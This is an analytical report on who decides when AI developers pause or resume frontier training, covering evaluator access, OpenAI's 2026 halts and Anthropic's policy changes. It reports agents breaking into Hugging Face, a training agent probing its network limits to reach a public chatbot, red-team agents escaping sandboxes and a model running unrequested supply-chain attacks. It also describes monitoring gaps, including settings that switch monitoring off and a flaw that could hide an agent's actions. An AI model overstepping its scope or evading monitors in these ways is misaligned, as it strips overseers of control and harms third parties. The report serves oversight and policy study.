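The percentages measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledged that scoring involved subjective judgement. Their benchmark was a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with colleagues earlier that year, and developers might reasonably dispute how well practices from nuclear power suit a much younger field. Anthropic's score also predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework. The study is good evidence that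 the frameworks let companies judge whether their own safeguards are adequate, but weak evidence about which company is safest.

### Comparing the possible judges

| Judge | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Almost everything | Deepest knowledge of the model and its safeguards | Low, since the company employs them | Usually can only recommend |
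| Chief executive | Everything, mostly through summaries | Depends on staff | Lowest, since the job includes revenue and competition | Full |
| Board | What management reports, plus what it demands | Varies, and rarely technical | Partial, since directors also owe duties to the company | Can reverse management, often after the fact |
| Paid outside evaluator | What the contract allows | High in testing models | Partial, since the developer grants access and sometimes pays | None, beyond publishing or refusing to endorse |
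| Accredited auditor | What the audit standard or contract specifies | High on security controls, limited on dangerous abilities | Better, if the accrediting body can punish lenient audits | None, unless a law or contract requires its approval |
| Government body | What companies offer or the law compels | High at a few institutes, with access to secret intelligence | High from the company, lower from politics | Full, if a law grants it |

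The people who know a model best work for the company that wants to release it. Moving the decision outside the company therefore loses some expertise, and how much depends on which part of the judgement moves.

Auditors are best suited to checking whether safeguards exist, and audit firms have worked with general security standards such as ISO 27001 for years. No comparable profession judges whether a classifier would stop a determined amateur from making a weapon, so specialist testers are a better choice for that.

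Government institutes can do some of this testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given the US and UK institutes early versions of its o3 model, which they tested for cyber and biological abilities. Intelligence agencies may also have evidence that outside testers lack about how many groups are seeking weapons. A government is a more legitimate judge of acceptable risk than a company because it answers to the people who bear the risk. But it may want its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, which is a reason to make it publish the level of risk it accepts before any particular model is up for release.

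### What outside reviewers of Anthropic's reports concluded

Anthropic's first outside review of this kind concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the same conclusion would hold for future models within a stated scope. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the overall rating but disputed parts of the argument. The reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and their methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to game the review.

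The disagreement over Anthropic's August 2026 report was more serious because METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold for accelerated AI research. METR could redo the company's arithmetic because it had access to the full report, but that did not resolve whether a factor of 1.97, just short of the required doubling, should count.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, published a pilot review of the previous report and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The chapter it is reviewing is the most relevant to misuse protections, so the reviewer best placed to judge them has weaker rights than METR. Readers learn less from a favourable review if the company could have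 blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

METR worked under similar terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of its post (METR, 2026).

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators.

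Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. In October it gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR staff are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on these risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

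Anthropic compared this with banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish.

OpenAI had already tried outside review on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A rule that requires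 a developer to repair a safeguard before resuming work should also require the evaluators to test the repair.

On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives their assignments and the main limits on each.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff they may interview |
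| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

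Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. He noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Their assignments also exclude testing the classifiers that block weapons requests and the protection of model weights, two safeguards on which OpenAI's thresholds most depend. All four could therefore report favourably while leaving a condition for a safeguard-based pause unexamined.

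In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors in OpenAI's new program seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved. Employees may still be reluctant to talk because, according to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration.

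Money is a further problem at Anthropic, which also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against combining the roles of business partner and evaluator. Anthropic's own policy bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports. Accenture might fail that test if a shared business counts as a financial interest.

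Both companies have described evaluators' rights to inspect and to publish, but no right to delay a release or a training run. If evaluators found a broken safeguard the day before a launch, they could warn the company and later tell the public, but the company could still launch. Publication may be enough to deter this when the flaw is easy to explain. It is a much weaker deterrent when the dispute is about how much risk is acceptable, because the company can present the criticism as a difference of opinion.

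### Do outsiders know enough, and can companies trust them?

Developers can reply that outsiders lack the context to judge a complicated system. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reported that the investigators had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. An evaluator in that position could easily mistake a harmless gap in safeguards for a dangerous one, or overlook a real danger.

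Most of the evaluators' ignorance, though, came from the terms of their visit. Six months on site, with freedom to interview staff and read their messages, would give them much of the missing context. Insiders also have blind spots, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against them as one reason for using outside assessors. Lack of context is a fair reason to let the developer respond to a finding before publication, but a poor reason to restrict whom the evaluators may talk to.

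The security objection is stronger. Each additional person with deep access gives thieves another possible way in, and CNA reported that the companies feared published findings would leak trade secrets. Evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed two notable security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using publicly available models. A developer that let evaluators copy the weights of its most dangerous models to their own computers would weaken its security in order to check another safeguard.

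Companies can address much of this concern by controlling equipment and premises. In OpenAI's summer pilot, the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, and staff accompanied them on site. These measures make theft harder without influencing the evaluators' conclusions. Pre-approving interviewees does much less for security, since an evaluator can learn a secret from an approved employee as easily as from any other, and it gives the company influence over the findings.

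The rule could therefore allow any restriction on devices, locations and copying, but require the developer to record every request for information or interviews that it refuses, and why. METR proposed in October that evaluators should be able to disclose such limits on their access. If a refusal concerns a required safeguard, the judge should treat that safeguard as unproven, and the pause should continue until the developer finds a secure way to show the evidence.

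## A worked example: OpenAI's halts from August to October 2026

OpenAI halted advanced training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and both times it decided for itself when to resume. It halted the first time because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and evidence that a new model, Astra, might have reached a capability threshold. It halted the second time because a safeguard failed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
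|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and pauses Astra work that misses its new security bar |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning; its largest run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
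| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra |
| 20 September | An agent in a training run reaches the internet; OpenAI stops the run, and later all similar work |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training without live internet access |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood Research publish their review of OpenAI's internal monitoring |
| 23 October | OpenAI discloses that it has resumed training |

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

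On 7 August OpenAI reported that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. As a precaution, it activated stricter controls, including isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the weights and monitoring of all Astra's agentic tasks. It paused internal Astra activities that did not yet meet those controls and let the rest continue.

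The confirmation came 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better than Sol on this test and also found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, Astra produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

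One browser and one operating system are arguably fewer than the "many" hardened systems in OpenAI's definition of Critical, so the designation still took some judgement. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification, but by then this had little downside for the company, because it announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

### What the threshold caused and what the break-in caused

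OpenAI's explanations of the August halt were not fully consistent. Its post of 18 August named both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted the company telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". At a briefing the same day, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that everything the company was doing was intended to prevent another such incident. On 1 September OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the break-in alone.

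Taking the measures one at a time gives a clearer answer.

| What OpenAI halted or tightened | Main cause | Reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Break-in | OpenAI halted them immediately afterwards |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, for two weeks | Break-in | OpenAI's explanation on 1 September |
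| Astra work below the new security bar | Threshold | OpenAI's announcement of 7 August |
| Monitoring of all Astra use with tools | Threshold | OpenAI added it after finding that Astra might be Critical |
| The largest reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Both | The run was for future versions of Astra, and the new training controls followed the break-in |
| Public access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Threshold | A Critical model needs stronger safeguards before release |

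The timing may settle the second row. OpenAI gave no start date for the two weeks in either post, but if they began before 24 July, they ended before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

The threshold therefore probably explains less of the halt than some coverage suggested. Fortune reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise described the slowdown as required by the framework. The framework does require safeguards during development at that level, which explains the extra controls on Astra. But it would not obviously have led OpenAI to stop reinforcement learning on its other models. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have kept those runs going while it moved Astra to safer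 systems.

Fortune also called this the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier, describes a pause in internal access to a model built for long tasks, after staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests and better monitoring. No capability threshold prompted this pause in internal use either.

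Rivals did not follow at once. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. However, it announced its own training delay in November. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping development altogether. After its two-week pause, OpenAI continued with smaller training runs under stricter controls to study model behaviour and check its safeguards.

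### The evidence that the safeguards were adequate

At the end of August, OpenAI made separate decisions to restart its largest run and to release Astra. Its only explanation for the restart was that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It published much more about the release, because it had to show that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk both of people misusing Astra and of Astra taking unauthorised actions.

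On the first risk, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The share of attacks that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement. An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

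Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's monitors may notice a person who keeps trying. The calculation also leaves out the classifiers, which might catch a request that the model failed to refuse. OpenAI did not name a refusal rate that Astra had to reach, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 85% would also have passed.

For the second risk, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which give a model a very hard task and an opportunity to cheat by breaking into the systems around it. Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer after the reviewer refused one of its actions. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

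The UK AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. In a full simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, using a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on.

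| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Protections during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: refused a disguised or manipulative cyber request | 59% | 91.5% | The model's own refusals |
| OpenAI: tried to break into surrounding systems | 56% | 0% | Cyber safeguards not blocking |
| UK AI Security Institute: completed an unrequested attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | Cyber classifiers off |

The two tests of unauthorised behaviour measured different things. OpenAI counted attempts, and the institute's figure is for completed attacks, which depends on skill as well as inclination:

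completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If Sol attempted an attack in 60% of the institute's runs and succeeded in a tenth of those, it would complete an attack in 6% of runs. If Astra attempted one in only 30% of runs but nearly always succeeded, it would complete one in about 29%. A model can therefore attempt attacks less often than its predecessor and still complete more of them.

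Even so, Astra must have attempted an attack in at least 29.2% of the institute's runs, since it could not complete one without attempting it. OpenAI's result of zero evidently does not carry over to other settings. The institute's result means that the safety of the release depends less on the model's own restraint than the honeypot tests suggested, and that much of it depends on the classifiers, the limits on access to Astra's cyber abilities, and the monitors that can stop a task. It does not establish that the released version is unsafe, because customers get Astra with those safeguards in place.

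OpenAI had announced stronger protection for the weights on 7 August, but its public case for release in September also included no test of whether an attacker could steal them. Its framework requires security controls as well as misuse protections at the Critical level, so an outside judge would have had to ask for that evidence separately.

### What the monitoring does and costs

Before the break-in, OpenAI had monitored its internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs most closely, but had not monitored some other work involving tools. According to OpenAI's 18 August description, the new system begins with small detectors that read signals inside the model for every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning.

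OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Even if staff meet both deadlines, a dangerous run can continue for about an hour after the system first flags it.

The company estimated that monitoring takes additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference is the computation a model uses to produce its output. OpenAI does not monitor everything, so the increase in its total compute is smaller. If monitored inference made up 40% of the total, for example, monitoring would add 8%. The overhead also varies a great deal between workloads. A spokesperson told eWeek that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers.

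This is a substantial permanent expense, and OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its systems. Since a developer could have saved the money and time by skipping the work, the spending is some evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. But it is little help in judging whether the monitoring would catch a capable model trying to avoid it.

### The second halt

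The next test of that system came on 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release. During training, an agent had to find obscure information without using the internet. After failing, it probed the restrictions on its network access and eventually reached a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot one trial question and then 18 requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

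An alert did reach staff, but the automatic shutdown failed, and they stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had allowed half an hour for its most serious alerts. The damage was trivial compared with July, but the agent had defeated a barrier that OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening.

OpenAI had justified the run with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough to carry out. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption proved false, OpenAI stopped the affected run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not train the affected model any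 further.

This halt resembles the pause in an if-then commitment more than the August halt does. OpenAI already had a model it considered Critical, and it stopped because it found that a required protection did not work. No new test of dangerous ability was needed. The public release seems to have continued, since OpenAI's later statement on the restart mentioned only training and internal inference.

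Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming. An outsider with access could check whether the gap was closed. The red-teaming condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because OpenAI has to run the tests but did not specify what they must find.

### Resuming without the internet

For the red-teaming, OpenAI had its own AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and some of these weaknesses let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of the services that used them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI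 fixed the flaws and tightened network security.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That count starts when the company stopped the affected run, so the wider halt was shorter.

Asianet Newsable also quoted OpenAI's summary of the red-teaming, that agents had no easy way to get online without the company's monitors noticing. This is a weaker claim than the September safety case's assumption that the model could not reach the internet at all. It would still be true if an agent could get online with difficulty, or with the monitors noticing. That may be a reasonable standard for a system with several layers of defence, and OpenAI had repaired what the tests found. But it depends on staff or software stopping an escape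 in time, which they had failed to do on 20 September.

OpenAI also stopped the activity that had caused trouble. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and agents practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages. A developer that cannot yet make an activity safe can stop it and continue the rest of its work, and this restriction is easier to verify than a claim that monitoring is good enough. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company had not described those improvements. OpenAI can therefore lift the restriction whenever it decides that its safeguards have improved enough.

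OpenAI disclosed the restart publicly on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it had found in a review of their behaviour since July.

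### What METR and Redwood found

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood published the results of their summer pilot. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its recent actions.

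The review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while the researchers worked, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The findings support OpenAI's admission that its earlier coverage had gaps, but they cannot show whether the expanded system was good enough on 28 August, when the largest run restarted, or on 1 October.

OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but this assurance is unverified and does not obviously cover flaws elsewhere in the company. The public also did not see the results until three weeks after training resumed.

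### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

On 1 September OpenAI had described the original Astra's tendency to stay within its authorised scope as a particular strength. Within four weeks a successor had failed on the same point, so a finding that one version is well aligned is a poor guide to the next, even when the two share a name. The decision also shows that OpenAI's tests can produce unwelcome results, and that the company will sometimes act on them even when this disrupts a scheduled product.

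A safeguard against the model's own actions failed, and OpenAI responded by barring the model's release. No new capability threshold appears in the accounts of this decision. In November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back while it took more time to meet its safety standards.

### Who decided, and under which rules

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, leadership makes such decisions on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees them. The August and September announcements are written as the company's own judgement and do not name the people who made it. Outsiders tested Astra and studied the monitoring, but OpenAI did not need their agreement to resume training or release the model.

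In August, the published framework supplied the threshold, the duty to have safeguards during development, and the broad test for release, but not the security requirements that Astra work had to meet. OpenAI wrote that it had defined its stronger requirements, and begun to implement them, in the weeks after the break-in. It therefore wrote the standard for resuming training while training was on hold.

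The framework mattered even less in September, when OpenAI stopped because a safety case had failed and resumed under conditions it had announced with the halt. Three days before the restart, it published guidelines for future safety cases. They recommend stopping a run automatically after a serious alert and keeping records that agents cannot alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them, so on 1 October they were still only recommendations.

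There are good reasons to write standards this way. Nobody drafting in April 2025 could have listed the weaknesses that agents exploited in 2026, and a company that followed the old text exactly might have resumed with worse protections. But OpenAI wanted to resume and was losing research time every day. A developer in that position can lower the standard to match whatever it has managed to build, without anyone outside noticing. Publishing the standard before testing against it reduces that temptation. OpenAI came closer to doing this in September than in August, although its conditions included no passing score.

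In August OpenAI promised a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan as part of a broader tightening of standards. The new version had apparently not appeared by late November. OpenAI had instead published a post on 18 November describing its current practice, which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment.

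That is stricter than the 2025 framework in one respect, because every model now faces a review before staff can use it for practical work. It is vaguer about who conducts the review, since OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations are a regular part of the process under the 2025 framework. The wording may just be loose. Until the new framework appears, anyone checking OpenAI's next restart has to use the 2025 framework and a series of later posts, including guidelines that the company expects to change.

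## Clauses that let a developer proceed without the safeguards

OpenAI ended its 2026 halts by judging that its safeguards had become good enough. Frameworks also let developers proceed in some cases when safeguards fall short of the original requirement. Under a marginal-risk clause, a developer may relax its safeguards if a rival has already released a comparably dangerous model without them. Developers can also change the requirements in frameworks they wrote themselves.

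### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a marginal-risk clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the risk has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that adjusting does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

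The argument for such a clause is that a person refused by one model can go to another. Suppose 20 groups a year want help with a weapon, one in ten of those that get help causes a catastrophe, and a rival's unprotected model helps anyone who asks. If all 20 groups use that model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent nothing. But suppose five of them do not know about the rival's model or would fail with it because it is less capable. If OpenAI dropped its safeguards, the added risk would be:

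5 × 0.1 = 0.5 catastrophes per year

In this example, the rival's model already causes 1.5 a year, so OpenAI would increase the total by a third. OpenAI decides whether that increase is "meaningful", and its share looks smaller when the rival does more harm.

The argument fails for accidents, because an accident that one company avoids by pausing does not happen at another company instead. If two companies each run a poorly contained model with a 2% chance per year of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 4%. If either company pauses, the chance falls to 2%. Theft works similarly, since a second badly protected model gives thieves a second target. A marginal-risk clause therefore makes some sense for misuse protections and very little for containment or weight security. OpenAI did not draw this distinction when it announced the clause.

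The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents a developer from matching the worst safeguards on the market, but it does not prevent a general decline. If every developer had the same clause, one careless company could bring the others down to just above its own level without any of them breaching the condition. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a broader charge in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The marginal-risk clause and the chief executive's power to accept the remaining risk give that charge some support.

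Anthropic's policies also had a clause like this, in a footnote that Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, traced through successive versions.

| Policy | What a rival must do | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Develop AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or be about to | Lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate |
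| OpenAI (2025) | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, subject to conditions |

The 2023 clause was for an extreme emergency. The 2024 clause was much wider, because it could apply once an ordinary competitor was on course to pass a threshold, even if that competitor had not released anything.

### Amending the framework

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It does not have to give advance notice, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only on the day it starts to apply.

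Amendments are necessary, since nobody can write good rules for models that do not yet exist. But a company that amends its rules in the month a model nears the threshold knows which product the change will help, whereas a company that does so years earlier is revising a general opinion about risk.

Several of Anthropic's amendments came when the old rule was close to applying:

- In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to replicate and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. The ability now prompted more testing, because Anthropic had concluded that the levels it first had in mind did not need ASL-3 protection.
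- In March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It called the commitment unnecessarily complex.
- In May 2025 it narrowed the insiders covered by its security standard eight days before that standard first applied.
- In February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic admitted that its threshold for automating entry-level research was getting harder to rule out, version 3.0 replaced it with a much higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged the company to make an affirmative case that it had mitigated the risks from misaligned models.

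Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. It had already committed to publishing sabotage risk reports whether or not its models crossed the research threshold. But if a developer can amend a rule just before it applies, the developer is bound by the rule only for as long as it agrees with it. A drafter can reduce this problem by letting amendments that tighten the rules take effect at once, and amendments that loosen them only after several months' notice. Laws that require developers to publish their frameworks also make it harder to change them quietly.

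### What Anthropic promised before 2026, and what it removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. Versions 1 to 2.2 were all based on this commitment, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes it.

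Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. It dropped the ASL-4 standards, which it had never clearly defined, from its requirements, and made security at about RAND's SL4 a recommendation to the industry. It also dropped its duty to make an affirmative case about misaligned models. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation.

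Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do. But Williams and Freund could not tell from the text whether Anthropic would pause if it could no longer meet even these commitments.

### What the company will do alone

Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from what it believes the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Each industry-wide recommendation is a "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make.

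| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What it recommends that every developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel weapons | The same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detection and response | The same for well-resourced teams with expert help |
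| Opportunities for serious sabotage by AI | An account of its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automated AI research | Security research, logs of critical development work, alignment assessments, better attack testing and reports | Neither state-backed teams, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

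Anthropic's own commitments get weaker towards the bottom of the table, where the models are more dangerous. It promises specific protections for weapons, a description of the risk for sabotage, and a programme of work that might not be enough for automated research. The recommendation for automated research is very demanding and would probably require controls that even the company's chief executive could not get around.

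Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee that it will. It thinks third parties, probably under national regulation, should eventually decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is one of two kinds of document that replaced the old promise. It lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic reports whether it has met them. The goals are "not hard commitments", and missing one does not trigger a pause. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

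The goals vary in difficulty. One was to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic had done this by 2 April and then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Another was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic set this goal in February, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and was only moderately confident of meeting it. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. The goal was specific and had a real chance of failure, although Anthropic graded the result itself.

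Anthropic uses its Risk Reports to explain why it is continuing. It must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its model adds little risk when industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe its competitors' abilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

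Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows the detail involved. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and lists ways the argument could fail, such as a sudden change in abilities as models grow. This gives outsiders much more to examine than a bare statement that safeguards are adequate. But the old policy required work to stop if a risk was unacceptable, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to report the risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and continue.

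### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 covers three situations that depend on competitors. In two of them, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed.

Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety. It must then delay until it can do the same. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

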